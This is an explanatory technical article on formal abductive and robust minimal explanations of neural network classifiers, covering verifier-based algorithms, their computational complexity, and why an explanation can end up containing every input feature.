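# Abductive and robust minimal explanations of neural networks: scalability, and why an explanation can become the whole input

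## What is a formal explanation of a neural network's prediction?

A formal explanation of a neural network's prediction is a set of input features whose actual values provably guarantee the prediction, whatever values the other features take. The idea is part of explainable AI, which tries to make the outputs of machine-learning models understandable to the people who rely on them. It took its current form in 2018 and 2019, when researchers in automated reasoning began using logic solvers to explain predictions.

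The models considered here are classifiers, functions that assign one of a finite number of classes to every possible input. An input consists of features, such as the columns of a table, the pixels of an image or the words of a sentence. Each feature has a domain, which is the set of values it can take. The feature space is the set of all combinations of feature values.

Most neural networks in this literature are ReLU networks, which are stacks of blocks. Each block computes weighted sums of its inputs, adds constants, and replaces every negative result with zero. This last step is the function max(0, x), called the rectified linear unit (ReLU). Without it, the whole stack would reduce to one linear formula. *Delivering Trustworthy AI through Formal XAI* (Marques-Silva and Ignatiev, 2022) gives a very small example with two inputs, each 0 or 1, and a single unit that computes max(x₁ + x₂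 − 0.5, 0). The network predicts class 1 whenever the result is positive, so it computes "x₁ or x₂". It is easy to see why this network gives class 1 to the input (1, 0), but nobody can see why a network with thousands of units makes a prediction, even when every weight is known.

A local explanation accounts for one prediction on one input, not for the model as a whole. It can help a person decide whether to act on the prediction, and it can expose a model that is right for bad reasons. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) gives an example of each. In the first, a model predicts flu, and the explanation lists sneezing and headache as evidence for it and the absence of fatigue as evidence against, which a doctor can check against medical knowledge. In the second, a text classifier separates posts about atheism from posts about Christianity with 94% accuracy on held-out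 data, but the explanation of one prediction rests on the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which are unrelated to either subject.

### Sampling against proof

Those explanations came from LIME, the method the 2016 paper introduced. LIME randomly removes parts of the input, such as words in a text or patches of an image, and runs the model on each altered version. It then fits a linear model with a few nonzero weights to the results, counting versions close to the original more heavily, and gives those weights as the explanation. LIME uses only the model's predictions, so it works on any model. But the weights summarize how the model tends to behave on the sampled inputs, and they don't guarantee what it will predict on any other input.

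The same three researchers later moved closer to a guarantee. An anchor, as Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, define it, is an if-then rule: as long as these features keep their values, the model almost always gives the same prediction. For the sentence "This movie is not bad", which a sentiment model labels positive, the anchor is the presence of "not" and "bad". "Almost always" has an exact meaning here. Hold the features in the rule A, draw the rest from some distribution D (for text, D swaps the other words for similar ones with the same part of speech), and require

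$$P_{z \sim D(\cdot \mid A)}\left[f(z) = f(x)\right] \geq \tau,$$

where f is the model, x the original input and τ a threshold that the paper sets to 0.95. Nobody can compute this probability exactly for an arbitrary black box, so the Anchors method estimates it from samples, and the rule meets the threshold only with high probability.

A formal explanation is like an anchor, except that the prediction must hold for all matching inputs, not almost all. Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018), in *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*, describe an anchor as a probabilistic extension of their own exact notion, and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Logic-Based Explainability*, writes the formal condition as a probability that must equal 1. Raising the threshold from 0.95 to 1 calls for a different method, because no feasible amount of sampling can rule out exceptions in a large feature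 space. Ruling them out takes a proof about all the inputs in a set, and the proof needs the model's weights.

*On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2019) used a solver to check LIME and Anchors explanations of boosted trees for exceptions. Boosted trees add up many small decision trees and are easier to reason about exactly than neural networks. In the paper's running example, a small model classifies a pit viper as a reptile, and Anchors explains this with four conditions: no hair, no milk, no teeth and no fins. A toad in the same dataset is an exception, because it meets all four conditions but the model classifies it as an amphibian. The explanation that the solver proved correct has six conditions: no feathers, no milk, a backbone, no fins, no legs and a tail. On two of the five datasets tested, more than 99% of the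 Anchors explanations had at least one exception, and on two others more than 80% did.

These percentages make the heuristics look somewhat worse than they are, because many exceptions combine feature values that could never occur together. When *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2022) ruled out inputs that contradict regularities in the data, the share of correct LIME and Anchors explanations rose dramatically, though it stayed below 100% on most datasets. An Anchors explanation also only has to hold with 95% probability under a distribution, so one counterexample does not violate its definition. The toad is harder to dismiss because it is a row in the dataset.

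### Sufficient, minimal, minimum

Write F for the set of features, v for the input under study, κ for the classifier and c = κ(v) for its prediction. To fix a feature is to hold it at its value in v, and to free it is to let it vary. A set X of features is *sufficient* if every input that agrees with v on X gets class c:

$$\forall \mathbf{x} \in \mathbb{F}.\ \Big[\bigwedge_{i \in X} (x_i = v_i)\Big] \rightarrow \big(\kappa(\mathbf{x}) = c\big)$$

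Here 𝔽 is the feature space, and the large wedge is an "and" that runs over the fixed features.

Now let X contain every feature. The only input that agrees with v on all of them is v itself, whose class is c by definition. So the whole input is sufficient for any classifier, and we can know this without analyzing the model. Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026), in *FAME*, call this explanation trivial. Its guarantee is perfect, but an explanation is useful because of the features it leaves out, and a list of all 784 pixels in a small image leaves out none.

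An *abductive explanation* is therefore a sufficient set that is also minimal, meaning that removing any feature would break the guarantee. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018), in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, took the name from abduction, which means reasoning from an observation back to hypotheses that entail it. Here the prediction is the observation and the feature values are the hypotheses.

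Checking whether a sufficient set of features is minimal only requires dropping each feature on its own, not testing every subset. Adding features to a sufficient set keeps it sufficient, because fixing more features leaves fewer inputs on which the prediction could change. So if dropping one feature breaks the guarantee, dropping others along with it does too.

A *minimum* explanation is a sufficient set with the fewest possible features. Every minimum explanation is minimal, but a minimal one can be much larger, and one input may have several minimal explanations of different sizes. Finding a minimum explanation is generally much harder than finding a minimal one, so researchers mostly compute minimal ones instead.

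The terminology varies between papers. Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026), in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, still use the 2018 definition of an abductive explanation, and they list "prime implicant explanation" and "sufficient reason" as other names for it. Most of these papers call a sufficient set that need not be minimal a "weak abductive explanation". But *ExplAIner* (2026), which presents a query language for explaining classifiers, reports that the literature uses "sufficient reason" for both, so readers have to check which one a given paper means.

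### An example with three features

Take three features a, b and c, each between 0 and 1, and the score

$$4a + 2b + c - 2.5.$$

The class is "yes" when the score is positive. At the input (1, 1, 1) the score is 4.5, so the prediction is "yes" with a margin of 4.5.

This model has no ReLU, so we can do the sums by hand. *Concisely Explaining the Doubt* (Fernandes and Rocha, 2026) gives the arithmetic for linear models in general. It splits the score into the contribution of the fixed features and the contribution of the free features. Each free feature moves the score furthest toward a different prediction at one end of its range, whatever values the others take. Here every weight is positive, so the worst value is always 0, and freeing a feature lowers the worst-case score by exactly its weight, which is 4 for a, 2 for b and 1 for c. A set is sufficient if the total weight of the features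 outside it is below 4.5.

| Fixed | Free | Lowest possible score | Sufficient? |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | a, b, c | −2.5 | no |
| c | a, b | −1.5 | no |
| b | a, c | −0.5 | no |
| a | b, c | 1.5 | yes, minimal and minimum |
| b, c | a | 0.5 | yes, minimal |
| a, c | b | 2.5 | yes, not minimal |
| a, b | c | 3.5 | yes, not minimal |
| a, b, c | none | 4.5 | yes, not minimal |

The prediction cannot change if a alone is freed, or if b and c are freed together, but it can change if a is freed with either of the others. There are therefore two abductive explanations, {a} and {b, c}, which share no features, and only {a} is minimum. The second omits a even though a has by far the largest weight. A feature's absence from an explanation means only that the listed features are sufficient without it, so the feature may still be relevant to the model.

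The example also shows what a 95% threshold lets through. Suppose a and c vary uniformly while b stays at 1. The prediction then changes only where 4a + c is at most 0.5, a small triangle that covers 1/32 of the possibilities. The rule "b = 1" is right about 97% of the time and qualifies as an anchor, although setting a and c to 0 refutes it as a guarantee. (The Anchors search would more likely return "a = 1", which has no exceptions.)

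The gap widens with more features. Fernandes and Rocha trained a logistic regression, also a linear model, to tell handwritten 3s from 8s in 784-pixel images, with the option of declining to answer. For the images it classified, the minimum explanation averaged 253 pixels, compared with 361 for an earlier method that ensures only minimality. Anchors averaged 0.16 pixels, so it returned an empty rule for most images. An average of about a third of the image is a lot for anyone to read as a reason, but no smaller set of pixels would guarantee this model's predictions.

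### The inputs that count

Whether a set of features is sufficient depends on which inputs the guarantee covers. The formula above quantifies over the entire feature space 𝔽, so the free pixels may take any combination of brightness values. One can instead require the class to stay the same only on a smaller *perturbation set* Ω(v), a chosen collection of altered versions of v. Abductive explanations in the original sense use the whole space, while robust minimal explanations let each free feature change only within a stated limit. The definitions otherwise stay the same, and the whole input is still trivially sufficient. A set that is sufficient over the whole space is also sufficient over any smaller Ω(v), but the reverse is not always true, so two explanations of the same prediction may differ in length only because their guarantees cover different inputs.

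### What a verifier does

A network with real-valued features has infinitely many inputs to rule out, and its ReLUs prevent the feature-by-feature arithmetic used in the example. Ruling them out is the job of a *verifier*, a program that takes a network, a set of inputs and a property, and tries either to prove that the property holds on the whole set or to find a *counterexample*. For an explanation, the set contains the inputs in Ω(v) that agree with v on the fixed features, and the property is that class c keeps the highest score. In the example, a verifier checking {b} could return the input (0, 1, 0), whose score is −0.5. A verifier checking {a} would return a proof that the score never falls below 1.5. An explainer runs a series of these checks and uses the results to decide which features to keep fixed and which to free.

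A counterexample is easier for an outsider to check than a proof, because checking it takes one run of the network, while a proof is only as trustworthy as the program that produced it. The rules of the annual verification contest reflect this difference. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that a correct proof or valid counterexample earned 10 points, a wrong answer lost 150, and a timeout or "unknown" scored zero. When tools disagreed, the tool that reported a violation had to supply the input, and the organizers ran it through the network themselves.

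A *complete* verifier always reaches a proof or a counterexample, given enough time. The contest entrant PyRAT, for instance, is complete for ReLU networks. However, Boumazouza and colleagues note that exact methods quickly become intractable on realistic networks. An *incomplete* verifier is faster but may not reach either result. It computes bounds guaranteed to contain the network's true outputs, so if the property holds for the bounds, it holds for the network. If the property fails for the bounds, the verifier may return "unknown", because the bounds may be too loose.

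For example, let two hidden units both compute max(0, a), with a between 0 and 1, and let the output be the first unit minus the second plus 0.5. The output is always 0.5, so the class is always "yes". A crude verifier that records only a range for each unit treats the two as independent, so it calculates a lowest possible output of 0 − 1 + 0.5 = −0.5 and cannot prove that the class is always "yes". Better incomplete verifiers bound each unit with linear functions of the input, which would make the two units cancel here, but in deeper networks the bounds remain somewhat loose. When the verifier returns "unknown", the explainer can keep the feature fixed. The resulting set of features is still sufficient, though it may no longer be minimal.

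## How is an abductive explanation computed, and what does it cost?

An explainer can compute an abductive explanation by starting with the whole input, which is always sufficient, and freeing features one at a time. Each feature stays free only if a solver proves that the prediction still holds. Ignatiev and colleagues introduced this method for neural networks in their 2018 paper on abduction, which appeared at AAAI in 2019. The method takes one solver query per feature, and even a single query can be a hard problem for a ReLU network.

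### The network as a set of constraints

Besides hypotheses and an observation, an abduction problem has a background theory. Here the theory N is a list of constraints that describe how the network computes its scores. The hypotheses are the equations xᵢ = vᵢ, one per feature, and the observation E is that class c gets the highest score. A set C of these equations is sufficient if

$$C \wedge N \models E,$$

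which means that every assignment of values that satisfies C and N also satisfies E. Abduction also requires the hypotheses to be consistent with the theory, but that needs no separate check here, because the actual input v satisfies all the equations at once.

To check the entailment, the explainer gives a constraint solver C, N and the negation of E, which states that some other class scores at least as high as c. Any solution is a counterexample, and if the solver proves that there is none, C is sufficient. A solver used this way is a complete verifier.

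Take the score 4a + 2b + c − 2.5 from the three-feature example, with the input (1, 1, 1) and the prediction "yes". To check whether b and c are sufficient, the solver looks for a solution to

$$b = 1,\quad c = 1,\quad 0 \leq a \leq 1,\quad 4a + 2b + c - 2.5 \leq 0.$$

With b and c at 1, the last constraint becomes 4a ≤ −0.5. Since a cannot be negative, there is no solution, so {b, c} is sufficient.

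The formulation works for any model expressible as constraints, not just neural networks, provided that a solver can decide the resulting queries. The earlier exact method of Shih, Choi and Darwiche first compiled a Bayesian network classifier into a decision diagram, which is exponentially large in the worst case. The abductive method skips that step and works on the constraints directly.

### Writing a ReLU as constraints

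The weighted sums in a network are already linear equations, but max(0, x) is not linear. Ignatiev and colleagues used an encoding by Fischetti and Jo that turns each ReLU into part of a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. For a unit with inputs xⱼ, weights aⱼ, constant b and output y, the encoding is

$$\sum_j a_j x_j + b = y - s$$

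$$z = 1 \rightarrow y \leq 0, \qquad z = 0 \rightarrow s \leq 0$$

$$y \geq 0,\quad s \geq 0,\quad z \in \{0, 1\}.$$

The variable y holds the positive part of the sum, and s holds the size of its negative part. The 0/1 variable z records the sign of the sum. When z = 1, the unit is off and outputs zero, and when z = 0, it is on and outputs the sum.

For a unit that computes max(0, 2x₁ − x₂ − 1), the input (1, 0) gives a sum of 1. Setting z = 0 forces s to 0 and y to 1, which is the correct output. Setting z = 1 would force y to 0 and s to −1, which the constraints forbid. At (0, 1) the sum is −2, and only z = 1 works, with y = 0 and s = 2. Without z, the equation y − s = 1 at the first input would also allow y = 5 and s = 4, so the solver could return false counterexamples with values that the network never produces.

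The two arrows are indicator constraints, which modern MILP solvers accept directly. An older way to write them replaces the arrows with

$$y \leq M^{+}(1 - z), \qquad s \leq M^{-} z,$$

where M⁺ and M⁻ are constants that the sum can never exceed in either direction. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, point out that such constants are sure to exist only if every input has a bounded range. They also need to be reasonably tight for the solver to work well, which is why Ignatiev and colleagues preferred the arrows.

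A whole network is encoded by writing these constraints for every unit and using the outputs of each block as the inputs of the next. Many classifiers end with a softmax step that turns scores into probabilities. The encoding can leave this step out because softmax never changes which class ranks highest.

If every z were known, the remaining constraints would form a linear program, which a computer can solve efficiently. But each ReLU doubles the number of possible on/off patterns, so 20 ReLUs have about a million. A good solver rules out many patterns at once, but it isn't guaranteed to do so on a given network.

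### One query per feature

The *deletion algorithm* uses these queries to find a minimal explanation:

1. Fix every feature at its actual value.
2. Free the next feature in the traversal order and query the solver for a counterexample.
3. If there is none, leave the feature free. If there is one, fix the feature again.
4. Continue until each feature has had one turn.

The algorithm needs to try freeing each feature only once. If freeing a feature leads to a counterexample, the algorithm fixes that feature again. Later steps can only free more features, so the same counterexample would still be allowed if this feature were freed again. A second attempt would therefore also fail, so no feature in the final set can be dropped.

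Here is the algorithm on the three-feature example, in two orders.

| Order | Feature tried | Still fixed | Lowest possible score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | a | b, c | 0.5 | leave a free |
| | b | c | −1.5 | fix b |
| | c | b | −0.5 | fix c |
| c, b, a | c | a, b | 3.5 | leave c free |
| | b | a | 1.5 | leave b free |
| | a | none | −2.5 | fix a |

The first order gives {b, c} and the second gives {a}. A user who sees one explanation has no sign that the other exists. In this example, the result depends only on whether a comes first. More generally, every abductive explanation can be found by an order that puts its features last, because the algorithm then frees all the other features before it reaches them.

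The order c, b, a also finds the minimum explanation. In a linear model, freeing a given feature always lowers the worst-case score by the same amount, so freeing the features with the smallest drops first frees as many as possible. In a ReLU network, the drop depends on which other features are free, and no simple ranking is sure to work. Some order still gives the minimum explanation, but finding that order is as hard as finding the explanation.

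On images, the order in which the algorithm tries the pixels visibly changes the explanation. Ignatiev and colleagues explained a network that told handwritten 1s from 3s, first trying the pixels from top left to bottom right. The algorithm freed most of the top of the image and kept the bottom, because by then so many pixels were free that freeing most of the rest could have changed the prediction. They conceded that this explanation is logically correct but gives no reasonable hint of why the network chose that digit. They then tried two other orders, one starting with the pixels far from the center and one with the dark pixels, and the explanation moved to other parts of the image. None of the explanations for the 1 followed its shape. A 1 often fits inside the strokes of a 3, so its explanation has to include some background pixels to rule out a 3.

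### Contrastive explanations and hitting sets

The deletion algorithm guarantees a minimal explanation, not a minimum one. Finding the minimum calls for a different kind of explanation as an intermediate step. A *contrastive explanation* is a minimal set of features that can change the prediction when they are free and all others stay fixed. It answers the question "why not another class?", whereas an abductive explanation answers "why this class?". In symbols, a set Y can change the prediction if

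$$\exists \mathbf{x} \in \mathbb{F}.\ \Big[\bigwedge_{i \in F \setminus Y} (x_i = v_i)\Big] \wedge \big(\kappa(\mathbf{x}) \neq c\big),$$

and it is a contrastive explanation if no smaller part of it can.

The three-feature example has two contrastive explanations, {a, b} and {a, c}, and two abductive explanations, {a} and {b, c}. Each abductive explanation shares at least one feature with each contrastive one. A set that shares an element with every member of a collection is a *hitting set* of that collection, and it is minimal if removing any of its elements would leave it sharing nothing with some member.

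Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020) proved in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* that the abductive explanations of a prediction are always exactly the minimal hitting sets of its contrastive explanations, and vice versa. Their proof builds on Raymond Reiter's 1987 theory of diagnosing faulty systems. If a set of fixed features includes none of the features in some contrastive explanation, those features are all free, so the prediction can change and the fixed set is not sufficient. Conversely, if a fixed set is not sufficient, the free features can change the prediction, so they contain a contrastive explanation that the fixed set misses. The sufficient sets are therefore the hitting sets, and the minimal ones are the abductive explanations.

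So a feature that can change the prediction by itself belongs to every abductive explanation. The duality applies when a contrastive explanation may change the prediction to any other class, but not when the user asks about one particular class.

The 2020 paper also used the duality to list every explanation of a prediction. It tested this on boosted trees, not neural networks, trained on six tabular datasets. For a model that rated credit applicants in Germany, each prediction had an average of 59 abductive explanations, and listing all the explanations of both kinds took an average of 748 solver calls. One run of the deletion algorithm returns only one of the abductive explanations, and the traversal order determines which.

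### Finding the smallest explanation

To find a minimum explanation, it would be enough to list all the contrastive explanations and compute their smallest hitting set. But there may be a great many of them. The second algorithm in the 2018 paper avoids the full list by collecting sets only as it needs them:

1. Compute a smallest set of features that hits every set collected so far. At the start there is nothing to hit, so this is the empty set.
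2. Fix only these features and query the solver.
3. If there is no counterexample, stop and return the set.
4. If there is a counterexample, collect the set of features on which it differs from the actual input, and go back to the first step.

On the three-feature example, a run could go like this:

| Sets to hit | Smallest hitting set | Counterexample (a, b, c) | New set to hit |
|---|---|---|---|
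| none | ∅ | (0, 0, 0) | {a, b, c} |
| {a, b, c} | {b} | (0, 1, 0) | {a, c} |
| {a, b, c}, {a, c} | {c} | (0, 0, 1) | {a, b} |
| {a, b, c}, {a, c}, {a, b} | {a} | none | – |

In the second row, {a}, {b} and {c} are equally small, and a run that happened to try {a} there would finish after two queries instead of four.

The answer is a minimum explanation because every sufficient set must hit every collected set. If a set of fixed features missed one, the counterexample that produced that collected set would still be possible. No sufficient set can therefore be smaller than the smallest hitting set, so a smallest hitting set that is sufficient has the minimum size. The collected sets need not be minimal. For example, {a, b, c} in the first row is not a contrastive explanation, but it contains two.

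The algorithm always stops, because each new counterexample rules out the set just tried, but it may need exponentially many queries. Each round also requires computing a smallest hitting set, which is itself NP-hard. *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) nevertheless reports that modern optimization solvers can do this in practice, and that going through contrastive examples is often faster than searching for a minimum explanation directly.

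A single contrastive explanation is also easier to compute than a single abductive one, because the features that a counterexample changes already contain a contrastive explanation. According to Ignatiev and colleagues, computing one contrastive explanation needs a logarithmic number of solver calls, while every algorithm they knew of for computing one abductive explanation needs a linear number in the worst case.

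### How hard the queries are

Computing a minimal explanation takes one query per feature. If each pixel is a feature, that is 784 queries for a small image of a handwritten digit and 50,176 for an image of 224 by 224 pixels. The queries have to run one after another because each depends on the earlier answers. Izza and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Efficient Contrastive Explanations on Demand*, describe the large number of features as a major bottleneck for deep networks.

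Complexity theory classifies how hard a single query is. A problem is in the class NP if every "yes" answer has evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP. A polynomial-time algorithm for any one of them would yield one for every problem in NP, but most computer scientists believe no such algorithm exists.

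Deciding whether a ReLU network maps some input in one given region to an output in another is NP-complete. Guy Katz and colleagues published this result in 2017, but Sälzer and Lange found gaps in the proof and repaired them. One gap came from using such an input as the evidence for a yes answer. Running the network checks the input, but its coordinates are real numbers, and the original proof did not rule out that they need too many digits to write down. Sälzer and Lange used the on/off pattern of the ReLUs as evidence instead. Once the pattern is known, only a linear program remains, and solving it also yields an input of manageable length.

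To show that the problem is as hard as any in NP, they translated a standard logic puzzle, 3SAT, into a network. The puzzle gives a list of clauses such as "p or q or not r" and asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies them all. The network has one input between 0 and 1 for each of the n variables. For each input x, two hidden units compute

$$\max(0, \tfrac{1}{2} - x) + \max(0, x - \tfrac{1}{2}),$$

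which is the distance of x from ½ and reaches its maximum of ½ only at 0 and 1. (The corresponding part of the 2017 proof was supposed to let only values near 0 and 1 through, but in fact it let through everything in between.) One more unit per clause computes a penalty. For "p or q or not r" this is

$$\max(0,\ 1 - p - q - (1 - r)),$$

which is 1 if all three parts of the clause are false and 0 if at least one is true. The output adds up the distances and subtracts the penalties. It can reach n/2 only if every input is exactly 0 or 1 and every clause is true, so deciding whether the network can reach n/2 solves the puzzle.

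This network has a single hidden layer and one output, so the problem is hard even for shallow networks. Sälzer and Lange show that it can be solved in polynomial time, however many inputs there are, if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit.

Deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete. Confirming that there is none is the opposite problem, and it has no known form of short evidence. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, proved that checking whether a set of features is sufficient is coNP-complete for ReLU networks, even if every feature is 0 or 1. A problem is in coNP if its "no" answers have evidence that is easy to check, which here is a counterexample.

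Finding a minimum explanation is harder still. Barceló and colleagues proved that deciding whether a ReLU network's prediction has a sufficient set of at most k features is complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, a series of complexity classes with NP on the first level. A proposed solution to an NP problem can be checked quickly, but on the second level even the check may need a solver for NP problems. Someone who guessed the right k features would still have to prove that no combination of values for the other features changes the prediction. The same question takes polynomial time for a linear model, where it is enough to sort the features by how far each can shift the score against the prediction, and is NP-complete for a class of decision diagrams that includes decision trees.

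Marques-Silva argues in a 2024 survey that these worst-case results are a poor guide to many practical problems, citing the simplex algorithm for linear programs, which takes exponential time in theory but hardly ever in practice. Solvers for NP-complete problems have also improved remarkably. But Marques-Silva still describes medium and large neural networks in that survey as a challenge that had been open since the first tests in 2019.

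### What the first tests could compute

Those tests ran on a MacBook Pro with 8 GB of memory. Ignatiev and colleagues trained networks with a single hidden layer of 10, 15 or 20 units on twelve tabular datasets with 9 to 32 features and 164 to 691 rows. Each network was at least 92% accurate. The explainer had 1,800 seconds per dataset to explain every row. The queries went to the MILP solver CPLEX and to SMT solvers, which combine search over true/false choices with reasoning about arithmetic. The published table gives results for Yices2, the best of the four SMT solvers tried.

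CPLEX took an average of 0.06 to 0.85 seconds to compute a minimal explanation, depending on the dataset, and never more than 2.75 seconds. Yices2 failed to finish one dataset and needed up to a minute for some rows of another. The paper concludes that CPLEX, the MILP solver, was consistently better. This slightly overstates the result, since Yices2 had the lower average time on two of the twelve datasets.

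Minimum explanations took much longer to compute. CPLEX finished nine datasets and Yices2 finished seven. On a dataset of hepatitis patients, CPLEX's average time rose from 0.06 to 2.89 seconds, and the explanations were about two features shorter. The time limit covered the whole dataset, so a solver could fail even if it was able to explain every row. With 691 rows, for example, an average of 2.7 seconds per row was too slow.

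The method reached its limit on images. The experiments used MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images with 784 pixels each, and networks with 15 or 20 hidden units trained to distinguish only two digits. On average, CPLEX took about 53 seconds to find a minimal explanation, which kept nearly two-thirds of the pixels. None of the SMT solvers found a minimal explanation within an hour, and no solver of either kind found a minimum one.

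The 53 seconds is about 0.07 seconds per query, compared with less than 0.03 for the tables. Each query was only moderately slower because the networks had no more hidden units than before, so most of the extra time came from the number of queries. A network with more hidden units would also make each query harder, but these tests didn't include one.

The run times are now mainly of historical interest. Verifiers built for neural networks already existed in 2018, but the researchers didn't test them because their explainer had to add and remove constraints between queries without starting over. Gomes, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) still use the deletion algorithm in *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification*, but cut its running time by up to 89% by settling some queries with quick estimates and simplifying the rest.

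## Why can an abductive explanation grow to cover the whole input?

The length of an abductive explanation depends on the model, the input and the values that free features may take, not on how fast the queries run. For some inputs, the explanation contains every feature. This happens exactly when each feature, varied on its own, can change the predicted class. In that case, no shorter explanation exists for a better search to find.

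### The exact condition

As before, F is the set of all features, v the actual input and c its class. F is an abductive explanation if and only if, for every feature i,

$$\exists \mathbf{x} \in \mathbb{F}.\ \Big[\bigwedge_{j \neq i} (x_j = v_j)\Big] \wedge \big(\kappa(\mathbf{x}) \neq c\big).$$

In words, some input differs from v only in feature i and belongs to another class.

The full feature set F is always sufficient, so it is an abductive explanation if it is also minimal. To test minimality, it is enough to drop each feature i on its own, with all the others held fixed. Dropping i breaks the guarantee exactly when some value of i flips the prediction, so F is minimal if and only if every feature has such a value.

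In that case F is also the only sufficient set. Any smaller set leaves out at least one feature i. If that set were sufficient, the set of all features except i would be too, because adding features to a sufficient set keeps it sufficient. But some value of i flips the prediction when the other features are fixed, so neither set is sufficient. F is therefore the minimum explanation, and neither another traversal order nor the hitting-set algorithm can find a smaller one.

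Hitting-set duality leads to the same result. If every feature can flip the prediction alone, the contrastive explanations are the single-feature sets {1}, {2} and so on, because any larger set contains one of these and so isn't minimal. An abductive explanation must share a feature with every contrastive explanation, so the only one is F, the whole input.

Huang, Cooper and colleagues (2022), in *Feature Necessity & Relevancy in ML Classifier Explanations*, call a feature necessary if every abductive explanation contains it. They prove that the necessary features are exactly those that can flip the prediction when changed alone. *ExplAIner* gives an example with four features where one input has the explanations {1, 2} and {1, 3, 4}, so only feature 1 is necessary. An explanation is the whole input exactly when every feature is necessary. If only some are, every explanation still has at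 least as many features as there are necessary ones.

Someone who doubts a whole-input explanation can check it without trusting a verifier, because the evidence is one counterexample per feature. (An explainer may also return the whole input because its verifier could not decide the queries, but then it has no such list.)

The counterexamples are easy to find if the network has a single hidden layer. As one feature moves through its range, each ReLU switches on or off at most once, and the scores change linearly between the switching points, so running the network at each switching point and at both ends of the range is enough. With 20 hidden units, that takes at most 22 runs per feature, or about 17,000 runs for a 784-pixel image. Deeper networks can have many more switching points.

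### A thin margin

The three-feature example from the first section had the score 4a + 2b + c − 2.5. Raising its threshold, the number subtracted at the end, to 6.5 gives

$$4a + 2b + c - 6.5.$$

At (1, 1, 1) the class is still "yes", but the margin has now shrunk from 4.5 to 0.5. Setting a to 0 lowers the score to −3.5, setting b to 0 lowers it to −1.5, and setting c to 0 lowers it to −0.5. Changing any one feature flips the class, so {a, b, c} is the only abductive explanation.

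Other thresholds give results in between.

| Threshold | Margin at (1, 1, 1) | Features that can flip the class alone | Abductive explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.5 | 0.5 | a, b, c | {a, b, c} |
| 5.5 | 1.5 | a, b | {a, b} |
| 4.5 | 2.5 | a | {a, b}, {a, c} |
| 3.5 | 3.5 | a | {a} |
| 2.5 | 4.5 | none | {a}, {b, c} |
| 0.5 | 6.5 | none | {a}, {b}, {c} |

The weights are the same in every row, so the length of an explanation is a poor guide to how much each feature contributes to the score. A wider margin usually means shorter explanations, but when the margin grows from 3.5 to 4.5, a is no longer necessary, and the longer explanation {b, c} appears alongside {a}.

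Whether an explanation needs the whole input depends on the weakest feature, meaning the one that can lower the margin least. If the margin is larger than the drop this feature can cause, the explanation can leave the feature out. So if a model ignores even one feature, an explanation of its prediction never needs the whole input, however small the margin is.

### Many features with small effects

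An explanation can cover most of the input even if no single feature is necessary. Huang and colleagues describe a classifier that predicts class 1 when at least two of three features equal 1. If all three equal 1, changing any one of them does not change the prediction, but every explanation must include two of the three.

With hundreds of features, the effect is much stronger. Take an image of 784 pixels, all at value 1, and a linear model that gives each pixel a weight of 0.05 and predicts the class with a margin of 2. A free pixel can fall to 0, which lowers the score by 0.05. Freeing k pixels is therefore safe only if

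$$0.05\,k < 2, \quad \text{that is,} \quad k \leq 39.$$

A single pixel can use up only 2.5% of the margin, so no individual pixel is necessary, but any 40 pixels together can flip the class. An explanation can therefore leave out at most 39 pixels and has to keep the other 745, which is 95% of the image. Every set of 745 pixels is an abductive explanation. There are more than 10⁶⁶ such sets, all the same size, so a better search cannot find a smaller explanation here either.

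The share of pixels the explanation can leave out depends on the ratio of the margin to the total drop that all the pixels could cause. Here the total is 784 × 0.05 = 39.2, so a margin of 2 lets the explanation leave out about 5% of the pixels. Leaving out half would take a margin above 19.6. Splitting the image into more pixels with proportionally smaller weights would keep the share at about 5%.

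The calculation assumes the worst case, in which every free pixel falls to 0 at once, because a formal guarantee must cover that case. If the free pixels instead took random values between 0 and 1, each would lower the score by only 0.025 on average, and about twice as many could vary before the typical image changed class.

Most real images are less extreme than this one. In a linear model, freeing a pixel that is already at its worst value does not change the worst-case score. For the logistic regression that told 3s from 8s, the minimum explanation averaged about a third of the pixels, rather than 95%.

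### Features without bounds

The features so far all ranged from 0 to 1. If a feature has no bounds, changing it can flip the class even when the margin is very wide. For example, the score 0.01x + 100 has a margin of 100 at x = 0, but setting x to −10,000 brings the score down to 0 and flips the class.

In a linear model with unbounded features, any free feature with a nonzero weight can make the score arbitrarily low, so a sufficient set has to fix every feature with a nonzero weight. If the model can output both classes, every input therefore has the same abductive explanation, made up of exactly these features, and the explanation gives no information specific to the input.

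ReLU networks behave in a similar way far from their training data. A ReLU network divides the input space into finitely many regions, and within each region every score is affine (a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant). *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that a straight path outward from the origin eventually enters one region and stays there. The same reasoning works from any starting point. The regions are convex, so a straight path that leaves one cannot return to it, and because there are finitely many regions, the path must eventually stay in one. *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020) calls this last region the "outer linear region".

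This matters for text. A text classifier first turns each word into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and these numbers usually have no natural bounds. Suppose the explainer frees one word and moves its embedding a distance t in some direction. Once t is large enough, the margin over a rival class has the form

$$p + q\,t,$$

where p and q are constants that depend on the direction. If q is negative, the margin eventually falls below zero, so the prediction flips. An embedding with several coordinates can move in infinitely many directions, and one falling direction is enough. If every word has one, the explanation is the whole text, however wide the margin was at the start.

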